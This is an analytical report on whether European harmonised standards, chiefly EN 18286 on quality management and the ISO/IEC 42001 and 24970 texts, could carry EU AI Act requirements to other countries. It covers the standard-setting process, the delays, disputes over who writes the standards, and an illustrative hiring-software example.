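# Technical standards as a route for spreading EU AI Act requirements abroad

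## How a technical standard could carry EU rules abroad

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and it also binds companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people there use the systems' output. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk AI systems, which are used for purposes that the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as hiring. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, still have time to prepare because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

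The Act states these duties in general terms. Much of the detail has to come from technical standards, documents in which experts agree on a common way of doing something, such as testing a product or keeping records. A company can follow a standard whatever laws its own country has passed, so standards might spread the Act's requirements abroad, perhaps further than foreign legislatures do by copying the Act. Whether that is plausible depends on where European standards get their legal force and how they connect to international standards.

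### From legal duty to harmonised standard

Since 1985, EU legislators have set only "essential requirements" in product law and left the technical details to European standards, a division the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set out its essential requirements, which cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 adds a quality management system, which is the set of documented procedures a provider uses to ensure that its AI systems comply with the law.

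The AI Act's requirements are deliberately worded loosely. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, give two examples: people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and data must have "appropriate statistical properties". A provider cannot tell from the second requirement which properties to measure. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, find a similar gap in Article 9, which requires the risk that remains after all precautions to be "acceptable". This leaves open to whom the risk must be acceptable, who judges it, and with what techniques. A standard can answer these questions, though probably not with numbers. Food-safety experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million, but AI products are too varied and too new for such limits, so Pouget and colleagues expect standards that prescribe a process and still require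 expert judgement to carry out.

The process starts with a standardisation request, a decision in which the European Commission asks the European standards bodies for particular standards. For the AI Act, these are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart. They accepted a first request in 2023, before the Act was final. The Commission replaced it with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which covers ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment (checking whether a system complies with the law). No standard may contradict the Act's definitions. Each must include a table, Annex ZA, that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and must list any relevant requirements it does not cover.

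Experts then write a draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it in a stage called the enquiry. After revisions, the national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result. A standard can lose content during the enquiry. Pouget and colleagues note that drafters sometimes end a dispute by dropping the disputed material, so the finished standard covers less than the Commission requested.

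A harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law, gains legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, and not when the standard itself is published. The Commission first assesses the standard against the Act and the request, and cites it if the assessment is favourable. For some other laws it has hired consultants to do this, but it is assessing the AI standards itself, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials went through all the drafts. The European Parliament or a member state can object after the citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw it. The first AI Act standard to be cited was EN 18286, on quality management systems, which became applicable on 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU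 AI Act regulatory purposes*.

Citation brings a presumption of conformity. Under *Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, authorities must presume that a provider who follows a cited standard meets the requirements the standard covers, and only those. This shifts the burden of proof to any authority that thinks the system falls short. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider who takes another approach must defend it "line by line", as *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) puts it.

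If the standards fail to arrive, *Article 41* of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements that give the same presumption of conformity. It may do so only if the standards bodies refused the request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights, and only if the Official Journal cites no standard on the same requirements and none is expected within a reasonable period. Common specifications are harder to ignore than standards, because a provider who departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal common specifications once it cites a standard on the same requirements.

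CEN and CENELEC missed their 31 August 2025 deadline. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reported that the Commission had no plans at the time to use the fallback, common specifications under Article 41, and legislators postponed the high-risk duties instead. This matters somewhat for the spread of EU rules abroad because Article 41 gives international standards bodies no role, so common specifications would lack the ready-made links to other countries that standards have.

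This does little for developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. Article 40 also allows for standards on their duties, but the 2025 request covers only high-risk systems. Model developers rely on a voluntary code of practice that the Commission has endorsed, but the European Parliament and Council point out that such codes give no presumption of conformity. At present, any rules that standards can carry abroad are therefore those for high-risk systems such as hiring software, not those for general-purpose models.

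### The European and international committees

CEN and CENELEC draft their AI standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Its international counterpart is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* compares the two as of November 2025. JTC 21 had over 1,000 experts and 40 standards published or under development, 31 of them meant to become harmonised standards. SC 42 had 82 standards, and its 51 participating and 26 observing members included the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and Russia. The committees share some experts, and about 20 of SC 42's standards also appeared in JTC 21's plans as contributions to harmonised standards.

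Two agreements make this sharing possible. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 links ISO with CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, which replaced earlier pacts, links IEC with CENELEC. They let experts develop a text once, with international and European votes held at the same time. CEN and CENELEC can also adopt a finished international standard, with or without amendments.

European standards bodies normally prefer international standards where suitable ones exist. For the AI Act, however, the European Commission wrote in its 2025 request that harmonised standards should not build on ISO or IEC standards unless these are compatible with the Act, meaning consistent with its definitions, objectives, requirements and obligations, and with EU values. The Commission says it asked for a new standard on quality management because ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems,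 has different goals and definitions.

The EU has much less control over the international committee, SC 42, than over the European one, JTC 21. It can set terms for JTC 21 through the standardisation request and can withhold citation of the resulting standards. The Commission may take part in SC 42's work but has no vote. Two JTC 21 participants told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had nonetheless intervened in both committees when drafts did not fit the Act. Hennessy and Mügge treat this with caution because it comes from a few confidential interviews that no one else can check.

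Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, which are binding rules for products. A member may depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate means to a legitimate aim.

Article 2.4 does not require other governments to use a purely European standard. If the same text became an ISO/IEC standard, however, governments drafting binding rules on the same products would have to start from it or explain why not. As a WTO member, the EU is bound by the same rule, so it needs a reason for going further where an international standard is weaker than the Act.

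### The Brussels effect

The usual name for the spread of EU rules abroad is the Brussels effect, a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. It has two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules everywhere of their own accord. In the de jure form, other countries write the rules into law. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, summarises the five conditions that Bradford's theory sets:

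- The EU market is large enough that companies want to be in it.
- The EU has the capacity to design rules and impose them.
- EU rules are strict, so that a product which meets them will probably satisfy other countries as well.
- Demand is inelastic, meaning that regulation does not change it much.
- The product is indivisible: for economic or other reasons, the company cannot simply make one version for the EU and another for everyone else.

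When all five conditions hold, companies comply worldwide. This de facto effect contributes to the de jure one, because many of these companies then lobby other governments to adopt the same rules, which they already pay to follow and their local rivals do not.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to the proposed Act two years before it became law. They predicted that both effects were likely for parts of the Act, and that a de facto effect was particularly likely for large US companies with high-risk systems. Their prediction depended heavily on the fifth condition. If compliance means changing a basic feature early in development, a company that wants a separate non-compliant version has to maintain two sets of technology, which can cost more than selling the compliant version everywhere. They expected this for medical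 devices and some systems for managing workers, but less so for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. Later writers such as Almada have been more doubtful.

Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* lists adoption in international agreements and standards as one way EU law spreads, alongside its direct application to foreign companies, its emulation by foreign legislatures and its voluntary adoption by business. When a country implements such an agreement in its legislation, Greenleaf calls the result a de jure effect "at one remove" from EU law. Standards work similarly. If the EU can get its AI policies into ISO standards, national technical standards will often follow.

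The label "de jure" suits agreements better than standards, because a national technical standard is normally voluntary and binds a company only once a law or contract refers to it. Under the standards route, a public or semi-public body adopts the text, as in the de jure form, but it is mostly up to companies whether to follow it, as in the de facto form.

### The argument for standards

The case for standards as a carrier of EU rules has four steps, and different authors supply them.

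Greenleaf observes that national standards follow international ones. If so, EU requirements written into an international standard could spread without any legislature acting. This is an advantage because Almada expects much of the resistance to come from legislatures, where lawmakers who care about digital sovereignty may deliberately avoid following the EU. A standards committee can adopt an ISO text without thinking of itself as following the EU.

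The EU must first get its policies into the ISO text, though. Hennessy and Mügge offer a partial example. An EU expert group championed the phrase "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and the idea then appeared in other countries' strategies, in recommendations of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and in ISO's own work. This shows that European ideas can spread through ISO, but "trustworthy AI" is a slogan and sets no requirement that an auditor could check.

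The next step comes from companies, which prefer to use one procedure in all their markets. Siegmann and Anderljung make this point about products, but it applies fairly well to procedures too, since a firm that has trained its staff to keep one kind of risk file has little reason to create another for Canada. Bisconti and Galisai make the point directly about standards, arguing that parallel work with ISO and IEC reduces the divergence between European and global practice and helps European industry operate internationally.

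Bisconti and Galisai argue that a duty which exists only in law "remains a general principle". To be workable, it has to become a list of tasks, documents and checks that a provider can carry out and an assessor can inspect. Without a standard, each provider would invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors would face different evidence each time. Bisconti and Galisai are writing about assessment inside the EU, but an auditor in Singapore can check the same list, and a foreign customer can ask for the certificate without knowing any EU law.

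The last step is detail, where standards differ most from copied legislation. A country that copies Article 9 acquires a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, but still has to work out what is acceptable. Almada adds that many countries may lack the technical and legal expertise to implement the Act's provisions on high-risk systems. A standard would supply some of that expertise. This is as much a reason to think that copied laws need standards as that standards work better than copied laws, and a country could adopt both.

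No single step establishes the strong claim that standards spread EU rules better than copied laws do. Bisconti and Galisai do not compare standards with copied laws. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that standards from bodies such as ISO might have a global effect, but ISO's rules may or may not match the EU's. Even together, the four steps leave a gap. Inside the EU, a provider follows a harmonised standard because doing so brings a presumption of conformity with a law that authorities enforce. Outside the EU, the standard comes with neither the presumption nor the enforcement, whereas a copied statute at least creates a legal duty.

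The argument depends on three conditions, the first of which is that the standard adopted abroad contains the EU's requirements. An international standard is the most likely to be adopted abroad, but it is negotiated with countries that have no AI Act, and the Commission doubts that such standards match the law. A standard written closely around the Act has the right content, but it is less useful to a foreign standards body because it is full of references to EU articles.

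Someone abroad must also adopt the standard. A national standards body could copy the text word for word, a government could refer to it in a regulation, or companies could decide to follow it.

Adoption must also change what companies do. This condition is the easiest to overlook because certificates are easier to count than changes in conduct. Bisconti and Galisai point out that general AI standards can require risk management, documentation and testing, but cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector. A company might therefore pass an audit of its procedures without changing the hiring software it sells.

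## EN 18286: the first AI Act standard, from request to legal effect

EN 18286, the standard on quality management systems, is so far the only AI Act standard to have gone from a Commission request to legal effect, which took almost three and a half years. It mostly concerns how a provider organises its work, so it covers only a small part of what the Act requires of high-risk systems.

### Two requests and an early review

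The Commission made its first request, C(2023)3215, in May 2023, almost two years after CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21. Legislators were still negotiating the Act, so the experts began drafting to requirements that could change. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the original deadline as April 2025.

In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC warned of significant delays. In June 2025 the European Commission replaced the request with C(2025)3871, which kept the same ten subjects, matched the details to the final Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025. The standards bodies had ten weeks to meet this deadline and missed it too. The second request expires on 28 February 2027.

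By February 2025, JTC 21 had sent the Commission six provisional texts, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They covered quality management, risk management, datasets, cybersecurity, bias and a "trustworthiness framework", which JTC 21 later split into logging, transparency and human oversight. By April, the Commission had returned preliminary assessments of all but the bias draft.

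The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the main faults concerned the level of detail of the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The reviewers used a checklist that CEN-CENELEC and the Commission had agreed for harmonised standards in general. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law.

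Another item on the checklist is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. This rule fits a quality management standard poorly. Article 17 of the Act regulates the provider's organisation, so the draft of EN 18286 could hardly omit its clauses on competence and on resources. EU standard-setting developed around products such as toys and medical devices, which an assessor can test directly.

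### The enquiry and the formal vote

The quality management draft was the first to reach the enquiry, which opened on 30 October 2025 according to Longterm Wiki. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a country whose standards body belongs to CEN or CENELEC can comment at this stage, even if they don't belong to that body. Seven of the 34 such countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, are outside the EU. Their standards bodies must also adopt the finished standard unaltered as a national standard.

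Two weeks before the enquiry opened, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had agreed on a package of measures to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the measures exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive each text for information and final comments. A draft could also skip the formal vote if the outcome of its enquiry was positive. In that case, JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments only in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

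Normally, a national body that objects during the enquiry sees the revised text and can vote against it. If a draft skips the vote, even an objection that everyone accepts does not change the version that companies will rely on for their presumption of conformity.

EN 18286 probably went through the formal vote rather than skipping it. The catalogue entry for the standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives its stage as "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval", dated 11 June 2026. One line in a database is weak evidence, but a draft that skipped the vote should have no closing date for one. The timing also fits, because the enquiry had opened more than seven months earlier, which left enough time to work through comments and revise the text.

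The standards bodies adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists it as published that month. The Commission then cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable on 14 October. The Commission's assessment and citation took about three months, and nearly all the delay came from the drafting.

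### What EN 18286 requires of a provider

In the October 2025 draft, quality means compliance with every AI Act requirement that applies to providers. This is unusual for a management standard. ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, is largely about meeting customers' requirements.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under the draft, it would first identify the legal requirements for the software, decide which of its activities the quality management system covers, and write a compliance strategy. Management would set a quality policy and assign responsibilities. The company would then divide the software's life into stages, from first idea to retirement, and set up procedures for design, testing, data management and documentation. Once the software was on the market, the company would have to monitor it, control changes and suppliers,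 report serious incidents and correct failures to meet requirements. It would also have to review and improve the quality management system as a whole.

These are mostly requirements to have a procedure and keep evidence of it. The draft also explicitly requires addressing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which goes beyond ordinary quality control. But its annex on consulting people about their fundamental rights is "informative", meaning it gives guidance without imposing requirements.

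Annex ZA reportedly links the standard to only two provisions of the Act. Article 17(1) lists what a quality management system must contain, and the first sentence of Article 11(1) requires a provider to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The presumption of conformity covers only these provisions, so following EN 18286 does not shift the burden of proof if an authority questions the hiring company's training data or human oversight arrangements. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced that the standard "changes everything", which is hard to reconcile with such narrow coverage.

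EN 18286 contains the EU's requirements under Article 17 in a form that could work abroad, at least in the Commission's judgement. The requirements in the rest of the Act are mostly not in the standard. A provider has to comply with those that apply, and the standard supplies a method for finding and tracking them, but they are set out in the Act and the other harmonised standards. A company that used EN 18286 only for products sold in a country without an AI law would therefore get the method but few of the EU's requirements, unless it chose to treat the Act as binding on itself.

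Providers of any size, anywhere, can use the draft standard, but it is tailored to those that operate in the EU market or intend to enter it. Its form is more international than its content. Many of its definitions come from the common text that ISO uses for all its management standards, and two annexes match its clauses to ISO 9001 and to ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management standard. A foreign company that already follows either standard could probably add the missing parts without starting again.

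### The unfinished standards and the postponed duties

The standards that would cover more of the Act's substantive requirements are not ready. By Portail Qualité's count, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and had 35 in development in July 2026. The drafts included those on risk management (prEN 18228), cybersecurity (prEN 18282), bias (prEN 18283), datasets (prEN 18284) and conformity assessment (prEN 18285), as well as the parts of the trustworthiness framework on transparency and human oversight. In October the European Parliament found that the quality management standard was still the only one finished.

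Risk management matters most here, because the quality management system must address risks throughout a product's life and the draft of EN 18286 refers readers to the risk management draft for more on fundamental rights. While the enquiry on quality management was still open, CEN-CENELEC expected risk management to follow "soon", according to its *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026. DIN, the German standards body, took public comments on it from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

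CEN and CENELEC had wanted the delayed standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026, which now looks very unlikely for the risk management standard. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the opening of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, counting from the German enquiry, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in late August 2027. Skipping the formal vote could save some time, but a poor enquiry result would add more. The Commission's request will probably have expired by then, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it again.

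The European Parliament and Council adopted the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026. Its preamble blames the late standards, and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements, for a heavier compliance burden than expected. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply. The changes to the dates are:

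| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also reduces the number of products the standards will apply to. AI in a regulated product can count as high-risk if it is a safety component, and the new definition of that term excludes AI that only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience. The Commission can also limit particular AI Act requirements for some products where another EU safety law gives equivalent protection. Manufacturers of those products may rely mainly on the standards for their own sector.

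A company that follows EN 18286 gains a presumption of conformity with a duty that does not apply until December 2027. Until then, the standard offers little legal advantage, which weakens the case for adopting it in Europe or elsewhere. A company may still want to adopt it to prepare early or reassure customers.

### Who writes the standards

Critics of JTC 21 object to its membership as well as its pace. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched online for people who said they took part in the committee and found 143. Its report *Bias baked in* reports that 54 of them represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones, including four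 current employees each from Microsoft and IBM.

The European Commission answered that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. It based this count on a March 2025 survey of committee members and experts by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, which the trade union confederation chairs. The survey asked respondents about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented (ETUC, 2025).

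The two counts may conflict less than they seem to, because an "independent" in the survey could be a consultant, whom Corporate Europe Observatory would count as business. Both samples are also partial. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 people who advertise their role online, out of more than 1,000 experts on the committee. The survey covers only people who chose to answer it, and its results are on an internal platform where outsiders cannot check them. The Commission had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants", so the campaigners are probably right that business has the largest presence, though their figure of 55 per cent is not precise.

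Headcounts are a poor measure of influence. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. However, national standards bodies vote on drafts, and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that drafted EN 18286.

Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards to be as close to international ones as possible, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. If these companies succeed, the European standards will be easier to use abroad, but partly because they contain less that is specific to the EU.

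Corporate Europe Observatory took its case to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, have consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents, much as it does for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that it held no record of affiliations, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also argued that a March 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice does not cover drafts or minutes. The court had ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, and in the Commission's view a standard joins EU law only when the Official Journal cites it.

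The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or participant lists, and asked whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

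The European Ombudsman issued her decision on 25 November 2026. According to the summary of case 1974/2025/MIK, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still urged the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. The decision assesses the Commission's supervision, so it does not settle the dispute over who dominates JTC 21.

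### The proposed reform of standard-setting

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules for all European standard-setting, to replace the 2012 regulation under which it issued its AI requests. The Commission aims to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it can fall back on common specifications. Companies could use interim results to help show conformity, and other standards organisations could contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes openness in computing.

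The proposal would also allow wider use of outside technical specifications, under defined conditions. This could bring European and foreign practice closer together, though perhaps by moving Europe toward foreign practice, the opposite of what supporters of the standards route have in mind. If the EU accepts a specification that companies abroad already follow, those companies don't have to change anything. How much the specification reflected EU policy would depend on the conditions and how strictly the Commission applied them.

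The proposal would also help EU standards spread abroad by giving the public free access, through dedicated repositories, to standards developed under EU law. The German standards body now charges at least €173.40 for the risk management draft alone. A foreign regulator or small company that only wants to see what the EU expects may well not pay that much for each of ten subjects.

The plan would strengthen the duty of standards bodies to include small firms. But the small-business association SMEunited objects, in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the plan risks reducing small firms' role in standard-setting to supporting EU legislation, when standards also matter for competitiveness. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, so JTC 21 will probably finish at least its most advanced AI Act drafts under the existing rules.

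## ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 24970: what passes between the international and European committees

An international standard should be easier for other countries to adopt than EN 18286, but it is less clear how many of the Act's requirements such a standard contains.

SC 42, the international AI committee, works on many of the Act's subjects. According to ETUC, SC 42's working groups cover foundations, data, trustworthiness and applications, and joint groups handle testing, functional safety, health care and finance. Portail Qualité counted 44 published SC 42 standards in July 2026 and another 48 in development. Hennessy and Mügge gave a figure of 82 for November 2025, which probably included drafts.

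An international standard can cover the same subject as the Act without setting the same requirements. SC 42's draft on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance, whereas Article 14 of the Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems. The committee's transparency standard, ISO/IEC 12792, is a taxonomy of the information that people might need about an AI system. An assessor could not use either document to determine whether a provider had done enough.

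The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems, as a way to meet the Act, but JTC 21 is building a European standard on ISO/IEC 24970, which covers logging.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation decides what its management system covers, sets criteria for acceptable risk, and assesses and treats its AI risks. It must also assess how its AI systems affect individuals, groups and societies. It then carries out monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and corrects failures.

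An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls, which are measures for dealing with risk. An organisation doesn't have to use them all, and it can add its own. It records the controls it needs in a "statement of applicability", with its reasons for including or excluding each one.

A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, such as BSI or DNV, whose auditors compare its management system with the standard. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks the certification body. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

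An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system, not the product, so the auditor does not have to establish that a hiring tool is accurate or fair. SC 42 is still drafting ISO/IEC 42007, which ETUC describes as a framework for conformity assessment schemes, including certification, for AI systems themselves.

CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 "without any modification" on 13 March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, and its members had until September to make it a national standard. The "EN" means only that it is a European standard, though a buyer could take it to mean a harmonised one. The adopted text has no Annex ZA, and following it brings no presumption of conformity.

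### Why the Commission rejected it for Article 17

According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission's AI Office signalled in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not completely match the Act as adopted. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that it had assessed whether the standard could cover Article 17, on quality management, and had ruled it unsuitable. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective of the management system.

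The two definitions of risk are:

- **ISO/IEC 42001:** the "effect of uncertainty", where an effect is a deviation from what the organisation expected, whether positive or negative.
- **EN 18286 (October 2025 draft):** the probability that harm will occur, combined with its severity. Harm means injury or damage to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment.

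The European definition of risk covers what a hiring tool might do to people, while the ISO/IEC definition also covers what might happen to the company. Unexpectedly high or low sales of the tool would therefore count as a risk only under the ISO/IEC definition.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, and refers it to other standards for advice on how much risk it is "willing to pursue or retain". This approach is sensible for investments but fits hiring less well, because a rejected applicant bears the risk and had no say in the criteria.

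The objectives differ in a similar way. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly while pursuing its own objectives. The CEN draft of EN 18286 has legal compliance as its objective, and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights as the reason for it. The draft and ISO/IEC 42001 compare as follows, though details of the published EN 18286 may differ:

| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (draft) |
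|---|---|---|
| Users | Organisations that provide or use AI | Providers of AI systems |
| Meaning of "requirement" | A need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory | A need or expectation that is both stated and obligatory |
| Outside requirements | The organisation decides which ones its management system will address | The provider must identify the legal requirements for its AI systems and plan how to comply |
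| Choice of measures | The organisation selects controls and justifies its selection | The provider chooses a way to meet each applicable essential requirement |
| After release | Monitoring, internal audit and corrective action | Post-market monitoring, control of changes, serious incident reports and corrective action |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation's AI policy to include a commitment to meet "applicable requirements". The legal requirements this covers depend on the country. They include the AI Act in the EU, but there may be very few in a country without an AI law.

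Another obstacle is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets providers choose controls from a list. Smith points out that a harmonised standard must not let providers make arbitrary decisions, and gives this choice as an example. ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore probably have needed substantial changes even with a different definition of risk.

ISO and IEC themselves use two concepts of risk, so the disagreement is not simply between Europe and the rest of the world. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide on safety in standards, defines risk in almost the same way as the Act does, and the draft of EN 18286 takes its definition of "hazard" from that guide. ISO and IEC have long used this concept for product safety. For ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42 used the broader concept common in management standards. An international AI standard based on risk of harm is therefore possible.

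### A hiring tool under both standards

In an invented example, a company tests its hiring software on 1,000 qualified applicants from each of two groups. The software wrongly rejects 120 people from group A (12 per cent) and 60 from group B (6 per cent).

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company would record this in its risk assessment and compare it with its own criteria. Suppose these allow an overall wrongful rejection rate of up to 10 per cent and the actual rate is 9 per cent. The software passes, even though qualified people in group A are twice as likely to be wrongly rejected. The company should still identify the gap in its impact assessment, which has to cover effects on groups. It could then retrain the software, add a human check, or decide that the gap is acceptable and document why. An auditor could check that the company had followed its procedure, but would have little basis for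 rejecting the criterion unless the gap broke a law or another requirement that the company had committed to meet.

Under the draft of EN 18286, the company would have to treat possible discrimination as a risk to fundamental rights. To judge how severe the harm is, it would consider how many people the software affects, whether the harm can be put right, and whether some people are disproportionately at risk. Its compliance strategy would also have to cover the Act's requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy. Under the draft, it could check that a fix worked by consulting people from group A, testing the software in real conditions, or bringing in independent experts.

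If the software were already on the market, the company would have to correct any failure to meet the legal requirements and control the changes it made. If the fault had led to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, the company would have to report it as a serious incident.

Neither standard sets a numerical limit on the gap. JTC 21's unfinished drafts on bias and risk management should give more detail on how to measure and treat it, but providers will probably still have to use judgement. A conscientious company might well fix the software under either standard. The Commission's objection matters in practice for a company that would rather not, because EN 18286 gives it much less room to call the gap an acceptable business risk.

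### Logging: an international text with a European addition

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can later trace what a system did. SC 42 leads the work on ISO/IEC 24970, the standard for this logging, and a JTC 21 working group handles the same text on the European side under the Vienna Agreement.

The draft that went to a vote on 18 November 2025, which CEN lists as prEN ISO/IEC 24970, defines a log and sets out what should trigger an entry and what the entry should contain. Possible triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, attacks, a human taking control, and a gradual decline in how well the model fits its data. Detecting unwanted bias is another possible trigger, so the hiring software could log the gap between the two groups once its monitoring found it. The draft also covers timestamps, privacy, storage and access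 by third parties.

The European standard, prEN 18229-1, depends on this text. In CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the enquiry draft, ISO/IEC 24970 is a "normative reference", which means that some or all of its content counts as requirements of the European standard too. The European draft then adds what the Act needs:

- events that may point to a "substantial modification", a legal term for certain unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose
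- events for monitoring after sale, by both the provider and the organisation using the system
- special records for remote biometric identification, such as the period of use, the reference database and the people who reviewed a match
- an Annex ZA.

VDE, the German electrotechnical association, notes that the European draft also distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its performance, from changes outside it, such as new users.

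*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) calls this a deliberate division of labour, with the technical specification at the international level and the link to regulation at the European level. This helps foreign companies, which can start with ISO/IEC 24970 and add the European layer only if they sell in the EU. But it also lets them leave out the European layer, which contains most of the legal content.

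As far as the public record shows, neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor the European draft, prEN 18229-1, is finished. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by early June 2026. CEN's catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives 28 May as the start of the draft's enquiry, four months later than JTC 21 had planned. Portail Qualité listed both as still in development in July, and according to the European Parliament, the European draft was still unfinished in October.

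### How legal content changes on the way

ISO/IEC 24970 also contains the clearest trace of the Act in an international text. Article 12 of the Act requires logs to capture events relevant for identifying situations in which a system may present a risk, and for monitoring the system after sale. The draft standard requires logging functions to record events relevant for nearly the same purposes, in much the same words. The Act was already law when SC 42 put this draft to a vote, so the drafters probably took the wording from the Act.

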